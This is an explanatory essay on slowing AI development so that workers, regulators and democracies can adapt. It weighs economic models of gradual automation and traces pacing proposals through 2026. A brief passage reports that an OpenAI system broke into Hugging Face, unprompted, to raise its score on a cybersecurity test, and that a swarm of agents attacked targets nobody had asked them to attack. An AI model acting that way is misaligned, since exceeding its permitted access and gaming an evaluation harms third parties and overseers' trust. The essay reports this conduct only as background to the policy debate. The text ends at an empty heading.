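# Slowing AI to give workers, institutions and democracies time to adapt

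## What the proposal is and who has made it

Slowing artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately reducing how fast it improves or spreads, or how fast companies build the infrastructure for it. The best-known reason for doing so is safety, because developers need time to make sure that very capable systems do what people intend. Another reason is adaptation, because workers need time to change jobs, governments need time to learn how to regulate AI, and citizens need time to decide what they want from it. The argument for adaptation rests on fairness and fair process, and people can make it without believing that AI might ever escape human control.

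Slowdowns vary in severity. A pause stops an activity completely for a time, and a moratorium is a pause imposed by law or agreement. Pacing, a term that spread in 2026, means limiting the speed of AI progress without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the word more narrowly in *How to pace the US frontier*, where pacing the frontier means moderating when developers in one country, or across the world, build AIs above a specified level of capability. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

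### What a slowdown can act on

A slowdown can target capability progress, meaning improvement in what the best models can do. It can also target adoption, the use of existing AI by firms, governments and people, or the construction of data centres, which house the specialised chips companies use to train and run their models.

A measure that slows one of these targets may not slow the others. If every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, a law firm could still spend the next five years learning to do the work of thirty paralegals with ten, using models already on sale. A rule that a doctor must sign every diagnosis would slow adoption in hospitals but not AI research. Limits on data centres affect both research and use, because training a model and serving it to millions of customers both take computing power. But they restrict only new capacity, so companies could keep using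 the data centres already running.

A limit on computing power alone also weakens with time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) in his own name while working at Anthropic, a leading AI company. He considers restricting the chip supply a good way to slow AI, because frontier work needs so many chips and they come from a very specific supply chain. But research on algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent, and as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restriction yields more capability.

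Most of the prominent calls for a slowdown in 2026 are for slowing progress in AI capabilities, but job losses come from employers adopting AI. Anyone who wants a slowdown to protect workers therefore has to explain how slower capability progress would affect adoption.

### The argument from adaptation

Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. AI changes work and the distribution of power faster than people and institutions adjust.
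2. The gap between those speeds harms people unfairly, or settles questions on which they should have had a say.
3. A slowdown would narrow the gap.
4. What people gain from a narrower gap exceeds what the slowdown costs.

Premise 1 is a claim of fact. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse and who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. AI models, by Amodei's account, went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is strong evidence about capability and about one unusually keen group of adopters, but weaker evidence about work in general. A critic who thinks most firms adopt new tools slowly, whatever the laboratories achieve, will reject the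 argument at this first step.

The "or" in premise 2 allows different forms of the argument. For workers, the problem is displacement, the loss of a job or earnings because a machine now does the work. This is unfair because the people who lose did not choose the speed, while others collect most of the gains. For governments, the problem is institutional capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge, money and legal powers a public body needs to do its job. A regulator that lacks them leaves people unprotected. The democratic form does not require any harm, because a change that everyone ended up liking could still wrong people if a few companies had made it irreversible before anyone could object.

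The argument depends heavily on premise 3, because extra time does not help by itself. One objection to the premise is that people rarely use extra time well. If legislatures and employers act only when a deadline is upon them, a year of slower progress does not narrow the gap. Another is the doubt that slower research would slow job loss. Carlsmith mentions a further way the premise could fail, which he calls an overhang. If the means of improving AI accumulate while a restriction holds it back, AI may improve suddenly when the restriction ends, before society has adapted.

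The harm from delay in premise 4 can be very large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. If he is right about the cures, delaying that work by a year would mean that people die who could have been saved. Another harm, according to a separate objection, is that delay favours incumbents (firms, professions or political groups that already hold a strong position). This objection can also weaken premise 3, because if only well-organised groups know how to use the extra time, it narrows the gap for those who needed the least help.

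### How the safety case differs

Carlsmith argues for slowing AI on safety grounds. He says that safety research takes time, and that humanity will be destroyed if developers do not have enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI will not destroy it. He therefore wants societies to be able to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, an ability he calls capability restraint. The AI Futures Project acknowledges many reasons to control the pace of frontier AI development but focuses only on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

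Someone who supports slowing AI for both safety and adaptation would still have to decide what the time is for. Safety researchers need time for their work, but machines may take over much of it. Carlsmith puts a good deal of hope in automating research on alignment, the effort to make an AI's aims match what its developers intend. It is hard to see a comparable shortcut for a 55-year-old bookkeeper who must find a new occupation, or for a parliament that has to hold hearings and then face an election. The tests of success also differ, because an evaluator can examine a model and form a view on whether it is safe to go on, but cannot tell from the model whether a country is ready for it.

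The two cases would also stop applying under different conditions. If somebody solved alignment tomorrow, the safety case would no longer hold, but the adaptation case might grow stronger, because employers would hand more work to machines they could trust. Something like this already holds for the systems now on sale, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate for what is coming, but he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, leaving the economic and social impact.

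### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The signatories wanted the pause both to let the laboratories agree on shared safety protocols and to give society a chance to adapt. They also objected to leaving decisions of this size to the unelected heads of technology companies.

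In March 2026, American legislators introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Calls from inside the industry followed in the summer. In June, Anthropic floated a "global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, to slow or pause AI development and give society time to catch up. The Scientific American article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found that the company gave few specifics.

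A statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with more than 1,200 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei's. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*). They wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they were not yet asking for a slowdown.

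Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did not sign, but he said in a podcast interview that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted by Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). An OpenAI system had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an unprompted attempt to raise its score on a cybersecurity test, and Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. His remark is close to the adaptation argument, though the context suggests he was thinking more of computer defences than of jobs.

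In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In January he had still held that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Louis Puel recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). His rivals answered the same day. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI and a signatory of the 2023 letter, wrote only "Dario is right", as Jack Brewster reported in *'Dario is right'* (2026). Altman also told his employees that OpenAI was considering a slower pace, according to Kathy Gibson in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026).

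Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down enough to steer safely. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Avery Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors.

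*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post, describes the delay as a pause, a word Amodei avoids. One company postponing one training run while its competitors continue is pacing rather than a pause. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" compared with the gap between American frontier companies, which is rarely more than a few months. But six weeks is very little time for a person to retrain or a legislature to pass a law.

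### What Amodei wants the time for

Two developments changed Amodei's mind, and both concern safety. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He thinks it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Near the beginning, the essay lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but that disruption is not one of his two reasons for slowing down.

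Under his plan, each company would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where current law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The November essay turns this plan into five principles for legislation, none of them about employment: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

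After explaining that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, Amodei briefly adds that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing". This is the democratic form of the adaptation argument, and he offers it as a further benefit of a policy he has already justified on safety grounds. Altman's reasons look much the same. Nick Bryant (2026), in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*, quotes him telling the UN Security Council that a 10%, 1% or even 0.1% risk of catastrophe is not remotely acceptable.

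Amodei thinks the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with the time. In his view, the models were too weak to show the faults that matter, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but it has much less force against a pause for adaptation, since a government can build up a retraining service or hire technical staff for a regulator without a powerful model to experiment on. It is unclear whether governments would have done so in those six months.

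Support has also come from people who don't sell AI models. In *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, published in The Irish Times on 21 September 2026, a columnist expects slowing innovation to be hard, both practically and politically, but supports it as the right decision. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race between a few companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But he would not let Amodei set the pace, noting that Amodei's company is currently winning that race.

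## Why gradual change is easier on workers

People who lose work to machines or imports often take many years to recover, and some never do. David Autor and colleagues used social security records to study American workers as Chinese manufacturers won more of the US market for clothing, furniture and electronics. Between 1992 and 2007, the average worker in an exposed industry lost half a year's pay compared with workers in unexposed industries. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites this figure alongside a study by Guido Matias Cortes of routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, which follow set procedures and are therefore easier to automate. By 2007, the wages of Americans who had held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% behind those of similar workers in other occupations.

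Losses of this size suggest that few workers moved quickly to equally good jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that workers who held routine jobs in 1985 bore about 70% of the fall in what those jobs paid. If workers could easily make such moves, the fall would hardly have hurt them.

Telephone operators are an older and unusually clear case. In 1920, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches that let customers dial their own calls, and by 1940 mechanical exchanges served more than half of the US network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and local newspapers to date the change in each city. They then followed individual women from one census to the next, using genealogical records because many women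 changed their names when they married.

Ten years later, telephone operators in cities that had switched to dialling were less likely to be working than operators in cities that had not. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations, and older operators in particular had left the workforce.

Young women who started work after the change fared much better. The number of 16- to 25-year-olds working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city changed over, but the employment rate for that age group did not fall, because young women became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand.

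An economy can therefore adjust to automation even if many displaced workers do not. An occupation can shrink without forcing anyone to change career in middle age if older workers retire and young people train for something else. This takes decades, so it protects people only when automation is slow. The national changeover was still incomplete after twenty years, but in smaller cities AT&T usually converted all its subscribers at once, so operators there had no gradual transition. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that workers with the least time to adjust, and the most invested in the occupation, suffered most. They did not compare fast changeovers with slow ones, so their study is better evidence of who was harmed than of how much a slower pace would have helped.

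Adjustment through new entrants also requires entry-level jobs, and AI may replace some of those first. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model careers in which junior jobs prepare people for more productive ones. When automating junior work saves firms only a little, it lowers long-run output because earnings come later in life, fewer people choose careers that depend on experience, and the supply of experienced workers shrinks. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) reaches a similar result for experts who hire fewer novices. In that model, automation can leave society worse off if society gives enough weight to the future. But Asriyan and colleagues find that the transition in their model is Pareto efficient, meaning no policy could make some people better off without making others worse off. A slowdown that helped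 later generations would therefore leave earlier ones worse off.

### The islands model

Gradualism means spreading a change over time to reduce the harm during the transition. Lehr and Restrepo study when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, using a model in which each job or line of business is an island. All workers start with the same wage, and the islands' products combine into one final good. Then a technology arrives that can make what workers on some islands make, and it gets cheaper every year.

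On a disrupted island the wage follows a simple equation:

wage = (1 + τ) / A

A is the productivity of the new technology, 1/A is the cost of having a machine produce one worker's output, and τ is any tax on using it. No employer will pay a worker more than the machine costs. Suppose the old wage was 1 and A has reached 1.25. The machine then does the job for 0.80, so the wage falls to 0.80. A 10% tax would raise both the machine's cost and the wage to 0.88. On the other islands wages rise, because cheaper inputs make everyone there more productive.

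Workers in a disrupted occupation want to leave, but getting a new job or learning a new skill takes time. In the model, they leave at a constant reallocation rate, α, which is roughly the share who move to another occupation each year. In the long run, they have all left and everybody earns more than before. The harm is confined to the transition, and it falls on people who happened to be in a disrupted occupation when the technology arrived.

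A temporary tax on the technology raises pay for every affected worker who has not yet moved to other work. While the tax is small, it reduces output very little, because it discourages only the machines that were barely cheaper than a worker. The best tax is higher when machines push wages down a lot, when displaced workers have had to cut their spending sharply, and when many of them are still waiting to move. As they move, the tax helps fewer people, and it should fall to zero.

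If the tax makes workers less eager to leave their jobs, the government should phase it out faster. In some of Lehr and Restrepo's calculations, the government should even subsidise automation later on to give workers more reason to move.

They applied the model to three episodes, choosing α in each so that the model reproduced the wage losses other economists had measured. In the table, a welfare loss of 2% is as bad as consuming 2% less for life.

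| | Routine jobs in the US, from 1985 | Chinese imports to the US, from 1991 | Colombian tariff cuts, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reallocation rate (α) | 2.7% a year | 1.8% a year | 3% a year |
| Disrupted workers, as a share of the workforce | about 28% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Their welfare without gradualism | −1% to −3% | −9.5% to −12% | −10% to −12% |
| Everyone else's welfare | +8% | +0.6% | +2.4% |
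| Best policy | tax of 7.5–10% for a decade, then a phase-out | tax of 5–10% until 2000, then a phase-out | tariffs still at a quarter of their old level in 2000 |
| Gain to disrupted workers | 2–4 points | 1–3 points | 1–2 points |
| Cost to everyone else | 1–2 points | 0.01–0.05 points | 0.1–0.2 points |

Gradual change is a partial remedy, even in a model built to study its benefits. The tax turns a loss into a gain for routine jobs, but it removes only a small part of the damage for workers exposed to Chinese imports or to Colombia's reform, because those shocks were severe and so few of the workers could move.

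Colombia also shows why a government may prefer to move fast. President César Gaviria's government first planned to cut tariffs gradually. It instead made almost the whole cut by 1992 because it feared that firms would not believe in a gradual reform and that opponents would stop it halfway. Lehr and Restrepo leave this political risk out of their model. They find that, on economic grounds alone, cutting tariffs this fast would have made sense only if about 20% of the affected workers could move each year, nearly seven times their estimate.

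### What one year buys

The reallocation rate, α, determines how many workers have time to leave disrupted jobs during a slowdown of a given length. The share still in those jobs after t years is exp(−αt), so half have left after 0.693/α years. That is about 26 years if α is 2.7% per year, and about three and a half years if α is 20%.

| Reallocation rate | Leave within 1 year, per 1,000 workers | Leave within 5 years | Time until half have left |
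|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (Chinese imports) | 18 | 86 | 39 years |
| 2.7% (routine jobs) | 27 | 126 | 26 years |
| 4.7% (routine jobs, with retirement) | 46 | 209 | 15 years |
| 20% (needed to justify Colombia's speed) | 181 | 632 | 3.5 years |

The 4.7% row includes the 2% a year that Lehr and Restrepo allow for older workers retiring and young ones starting their careers elsewhere. At these rates, 27 of every 1,000 routine workers would change occupation in a year, or 46 would leave if retirements count. In six weeks, the length of Anthropic's training delay, about three would change occupation.

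Even these figures overstate the benefit of a pause, because they assume that workers leave the occupation during it. Until the technology arrives, a threatened job pays as well as any other, and workers who don't know about the threat, or don't believe in it, have no reason to leave. Employers keep hiring and colleges keep teaching the old skills. Some older workers retire during the pause, but if newcomers replace them, the occupation has just as many workers when the pause ends.

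A pause like that delays the whole shock by a year without making it smaller. Workers get one more year at the old wage, which has some value, especially to someone close to retirement. But everyone else waits a year longer for the benefits.

Spreading the shock out helps workers more. Suppose a technology will eventually cut pay in an occupation by 30%, that workers who leave get their old pay back at once, and that α is 2.7%. If the whole cut comes on the first day, the average worker who started in the occupation loses about 2.6 years' pay over the first ten years. If it comes in equal steps over the ten years, the loss is about 1.3 years' pay. Most of that saving comes from higher wages while the cut is phased in, because few workers leave the occupation even in ten years. If α were 20%, phasing the cut in would reduce the loss from 1.3 years' pay to about 0.4. The saving is smaller because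 most workers would soon have left anyway, so mobile workers need gradual change less.

Even a complete delay can help workers if they know automation is coming. When workers in their model can save and borrow, Lehr and Restrepo find that the best policy holds automation back completely for the first four or five years. During that time workers build up savings, and some move to other work early. They compare this policy to announcing the technology and promising to deploy it gradually six years later. The result depends on workers having money to save, and the median American household had only $1,714 in liquid wealth in 2010. For workers who spend everything they earn, the best tax on automation instead rises and falls with their loss of income.

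A pause meant to help workers would need a credible end date and a gradual phase-in after it. A bookkeeper can plan very little if the pause might end next month or never.

### Taxing adoption is not the same as slowing progress

Everything so far concerns the adoption of a technology that already exists. Lehr and Restrepo also looked at slowing the progress of the technology itself, but found that this lowered welfare. When they let the technology advance at half the speed, with the same end point and no tax, overall welfare fell by 0.42% in the case of routine jobs and by 0.05% in the case of Chinese imports.

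The wage equation shows why. In the earlier example, a machine does a worker's job for 0.80. A 10% tax raises both its cost and the wage to 0.88, and the government collects 0.08 each time a firm uses the machine and can return that money to households. If the machine instead costs 0.88 because research was slower, the wage is the same, but there is no revenue to return because society uses up the 0.08 in making a worse machine. A government that already has the best tax in place always gains from faster progress, since it can slow adoption as much as it likes and still have the better technology.

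The most careful economic analysis in favour of gradual change supports taxing AI adoption, but finds that slower AI progress causes a net loss. This is a problem for anyone who supports slowing frontier AI development to protect jobs.

In theory, however, slower progress can raise welfare when there is no tax on the technology. This is more likely when displaced workers become much poorer than others, when they are slow to move to other jobs, and when the technology improves quickly at the start. AI might meet these conditions better than factory robots did. Lehr and Restrepo also weigh everyone's wellbeing equally, and a government that cared more about the workers who lose out could decide differently.

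The tax would also be hard to apply in practice. In the model, a machine always replaces workers, so it is clear what to tax. But an accounting firm may use the same AI system to replace one clerk and to help another do better work, and a tax on the system's use would fall on both uses. Slowing AI progress would be even less targeted, since it would also hold back medical research and everything else people do with AI. A tax or rule limited to certain uses in certain occupations could spare those benefits, if officials could tell the uses apart.

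### Other reasons to slow automation

Lehr and Restrepo want to slow adoption because they care about the people who lose from it. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that a government should slow adoption even if it cares only about efficiency. Displaced workers in their model expect to earn more once they find new work, but banks won't lend to them against that future income, so money now is worth much more to them than money later. Firms decide how much to automate using ordinary interest rates, which don't reflect how much these workers need money now, so they automate too fast.

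In calculations for the United States starting in 1980, automation left to the market takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy, a tax on automation, lengthens that to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6% and 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. Under this policy, workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, for a net gain to society of 0.20%.

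That gain is small, and the estimate changed a great deal before publication. In an October 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, twenty times the published figure. In the published version, it stays between 0.19% and 0.29% under alternative assumptions about savings, mobility and depreciation. Another of their experiments, which matters more for AI, found a larger gain when the wage gap between automated and other occupations opened faster than it had in the data. If AI displaces people faster than computers and robots did, the case for slowing adoption is stronger than these results suggest.

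Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning support a small tax on robots for a more lasting reason. In their work, as Lehr and Restrepo describe it, machines widen the permanent gap between people at the bottom of the income distribution and people at the top, and a tax narrows the gap before income tax does the rest. Since it responds to permanent inequality, such a tax would stay in place, and it is less a slowdown than a standing part of the tax system. Other studies disagree about whether there should be a permanent tax at all. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) calculates that the best long-run tax on robots is zero under its main assumptions. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs, such as office work, start to consider manual ones. (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have yet another reason for slow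 adoption, which is that society needs time to learn about a technology's harms.)

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) focuses on crowding in retraining, which Lehr and Restrepo considered important but left out. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, holds fixed the share of jobs that AI will eventually automate and varies only the speed. In the model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. When adoption is fastest, the share of workers losing their jobs each year equals the final automated share times the speed, divided by four. If AI eventually takes 20% of jobs and the speed is 0.4, then 2% of workers lose their jobs in the worst year. Doubling the speed raises that to 4%, but the total number who lose their jobs stays the same.

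In Levy Yeyati's model, a fixed proportion of displaced workers retrain and find new work each year, depending on how good the country's training system is. When people lose their jobs faster than the system can place them, the queue grows, and wages fall in the remaining occupations as retrained workers crowd into them. Some people give up waiting and leave the labour force for good. Two countries with the same final level of automation can therefore end up with different numbers of people in work. In one simulation, fast adoption leaves 83.5% of the working-age population employed in the long run, and slow adoption leaves 91.5%. Wages are about five points higher after fast adoption because fewer people are working, so a comparison of wages alone would favour the faster country.

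In this model, the best speed of AI adoption is slower than the one firms choose, but it rises with retraining capacity. A country with a good training system can adopt AI faster without driving people out of work permanently. Levy Yeyati therefore argues that governments should expand retraining and then let adoption speed up, rather than follow the usual advice to protect workers by slowing technology. Building capacity before job losses peak also does far more good than building it in response. On this view, the value of a slowdown depends almost entirely on whether someone builds training capacity during it.

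In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate too much when displaced workers end up earning less than before, as they generally have in the past. Retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, reduce this excess automation and leave less for a tax to correct.

Levy Yeyati's results come from theory and illustrative numbers, and no one has yet tested them against data on AI. They also depend on assuming that the harm from workers leaving work permanently outweighs the benefits of speed. Without that assumption, the best speed might be no slower than the market's. To simplify the wage equation, he leaves out the extra demand for the remaining workers that AI's added output would create, and he acknowledges that this overstates the case for intervention. The direction of the result is plausible, but choosing a speed based on it would be unwise.

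### Would cash do better?

The argument for slowing adoption depends on governments being unable or unwilling to compensate the people the technology hurts. In principle, compensation is the better policy, because nobody would have to wait for better products or cures, and the people hurt could still come out ahead. Lehr and Restrepo accept that if a government could send money to exactly the people whose jobs a technology had disrupted, it would have no reason to tax the technology.

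Workers who lose their jobs because of AI are hard to identify, because the government often cannot tell whether the cause was AI, a recession or an incompetent boss. The United States has tried to help workers displaced by imports through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offers retraining, longer unemployment benefits and wage insurance. Officials have to certify who qualifies, a costly and subjective process. For every dollar of income that workers lost because of trade, payments under the programme rose by less than one cent, and all government transfers together rose by about ten cents.

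Broader support reaches more people, but it also goes to many who have lost nothing to technology, and it weakens the incentive to work. Lehr and Restrepo therefore find that a government should expand the safety net only slightly in response to automation and rely mainly on the temporary tax. Where a safety net already exists, the tax they recommend is lower and ends sooner, so countries with more generous support than the United States would presumably gain less from slowing adoption.

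Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the benefit of their proposed tax would require the US government to pay workers in automated occupations about $19,000 each on average, or roughly three and a half months' pay. The total would be $1.1 trillion, about forty times the value of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Congress budgeted $551 million for that program in 2022, which is worth about $27.6 billion if one adds up all future years in the same way.

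The comparison makes cash look worse than it is. A payment of $1.1 trillion moves money from some people to others, and the only losses are the harm that taxes do to incentives and the cost of administration. Slower automation also moves money to the workers, through higher wages, and others pay for it through lower wages and dividends. A legislature may accept that cost more easily because it never appears in a budget. Beraja and Zorzi show that adequate compensation would be far larger than anything the United States has tried, but they do not show that it would be wasteful.

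Workers might not want to slow automation by taxing those who invest in it. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2025), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, ask which policy workers would vote for if they could pay themselves a partial basic income. In the long run workers would tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for it, but during the transition they would lower taxes on capital and accept smaller payments, because more investment would eventually raise their incomes. Atolia and colleagues find that workers gain 0.7% from this policy, while entrepreneurs gain 21.6%. A voter who cared about inequality as well as income could reasonably reject it.

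Cash replaces a displaced worker's lost income and can pay for a course, but it doesn't create more training places when courses are full, and it may not persuade a 58-year-old to start again. Slower adoption lets that person work until retirement. But a government that won't pay for compensation may not be willing to tax automation either, and the same companies would probably oppose both policies. A slowdown is the better choice only where it is easier to enact and to target than support for the people who lose out.

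### If AI takes most jobs

All of these models assume that displaced workers have somewhere to go. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, wages on the undisrupted islands rise as the technology improves. About half of the occupations in Beraja and Zorzi's model can never be automated, and Levy Yeyati assumes a fixed set of tasks that AI cannot do. These assumptions are reasonable for industrial robots and office software, but if AI learns to do most jobs, a clerk could spend two years training as a paralegal only to find that job automated too. A high reallocation rate would then no longer mean that workers were safe.

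The arguments for a temporary tax would also change. Beraja and Zorzi's argument assumes that workers will earn more later but cannot borrow against those earnings now. If their incomes never recover, they have nothing to borrow against and need a permanent share of what the machines produce. Lehr and Restrepo prefer a tax on technology to general income support because only a minority of workers lose out. If most people lose out, general support goes mostly to those harmed, which largely removes the main objection to it. As AI replaces more jobs, the case for compensating workers grows stronger relative to the case for helping them move to other jobs.

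Time could still help in that situation, but governments would need it to create a new way to distribute income rather than to retrain people. The whole economy might depend on whether they do. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), rapid AI progress causes an economic contraction if institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little. Slow adoption gives institutions time to absorb the displacement.

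But governments may not get a clear warning. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose how to combine people and AI, and finds that unemployment can rise gradually as AI improves and then suddenly jump. A few years of mild job losses would be weak evidence that the transition would be gradual, and a government that waited for high unemployment before preparing could lose most of the time it had to prepare.

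## Why regulators might need more time

Governments prepare slowly even when they start early. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. ChatGPT came out six days before the member states agreed on their negotiating position. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software that helps employers hire and manage workers, have been postponed until December 2027.

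Regulators also need staff to enforce the law, and hiring them can take time. In May 2024 the Commission announced that its new AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). In autumn 2025 the office had about 125 and still lacked a head for its safety unit (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). It passed 140 only in 2026 (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). When enforcement began, the compliance and safety units had 71 people in total (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200. The Commission hopes to add about 40 people during 2027, if the budget allows.

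More time would not have solved all of this. Transformer blames rigid pay scales, a months-long hiring process and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 with more than twice the money, pay above the usual civil service rates and freedom to hire most nationalities. By August 2025 it had about 250 people. It has no AI law to enforce, but its growth shows that a government can hire much faster if it wants to.

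AI developers work on shorter timescales than regulators. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an average of 21 months per major version. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The tasks are mostly software work, so the trend is weak evidence of how fast schools or hospitals are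 changing.

| | Time taken |
|---|---|
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months |
| AI Act, proposal to start of enforcement | 5 years 3 months |
| AI Act, proposal to rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6 years 7 months |
| AI Office, announcement to 140 staff | about 2 years |
| OpenAI, one numbered generation to the next | 21 months on average |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | about 2.5 months |
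| AI time horizon, one doubling | 3.6 months |

Laws don't need to change with every new AI model, but slow lawmaking becomes a problem when new models stop a rule from doing what it was meant to do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the threshold would have been out of date within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold.

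In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He considers recent policy at least a year behind the technology. But he asks for faster government rather than slower AI, with mandatory testing of frontier models and a power to block dangerous ones. He also worries about regulators holding up good products. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and AI could lead to far more candidates than agencies can handle.

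Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts, collect information and test models now, without slowing AI. This is a serious alternative to a slowdown because it costs taxpayers money but doesn't delay anyone's research. It works only if governments can build capacity as fast as they need it, but the AI Office took two years to reach the size it was meant to have on its first day.

### The Collingridge dilemma

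Even a fast legislature would have had trouble regulating AI in 2023, because nobody knew exactly which harms to legislate against. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. Later they can see the harm, but by then firms have built their businesses around the technology and people rely on it, so changing it is expensive.

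Anthropic has run into the first half of the dilemma with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei writes that when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance work, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute, so Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

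As a technology spreads, people learn more about its harms and come to depend on it more. A slowdown eases the dilemma if it slows the growth of dependence more than the growth of knowledge.

### What waiting can buy

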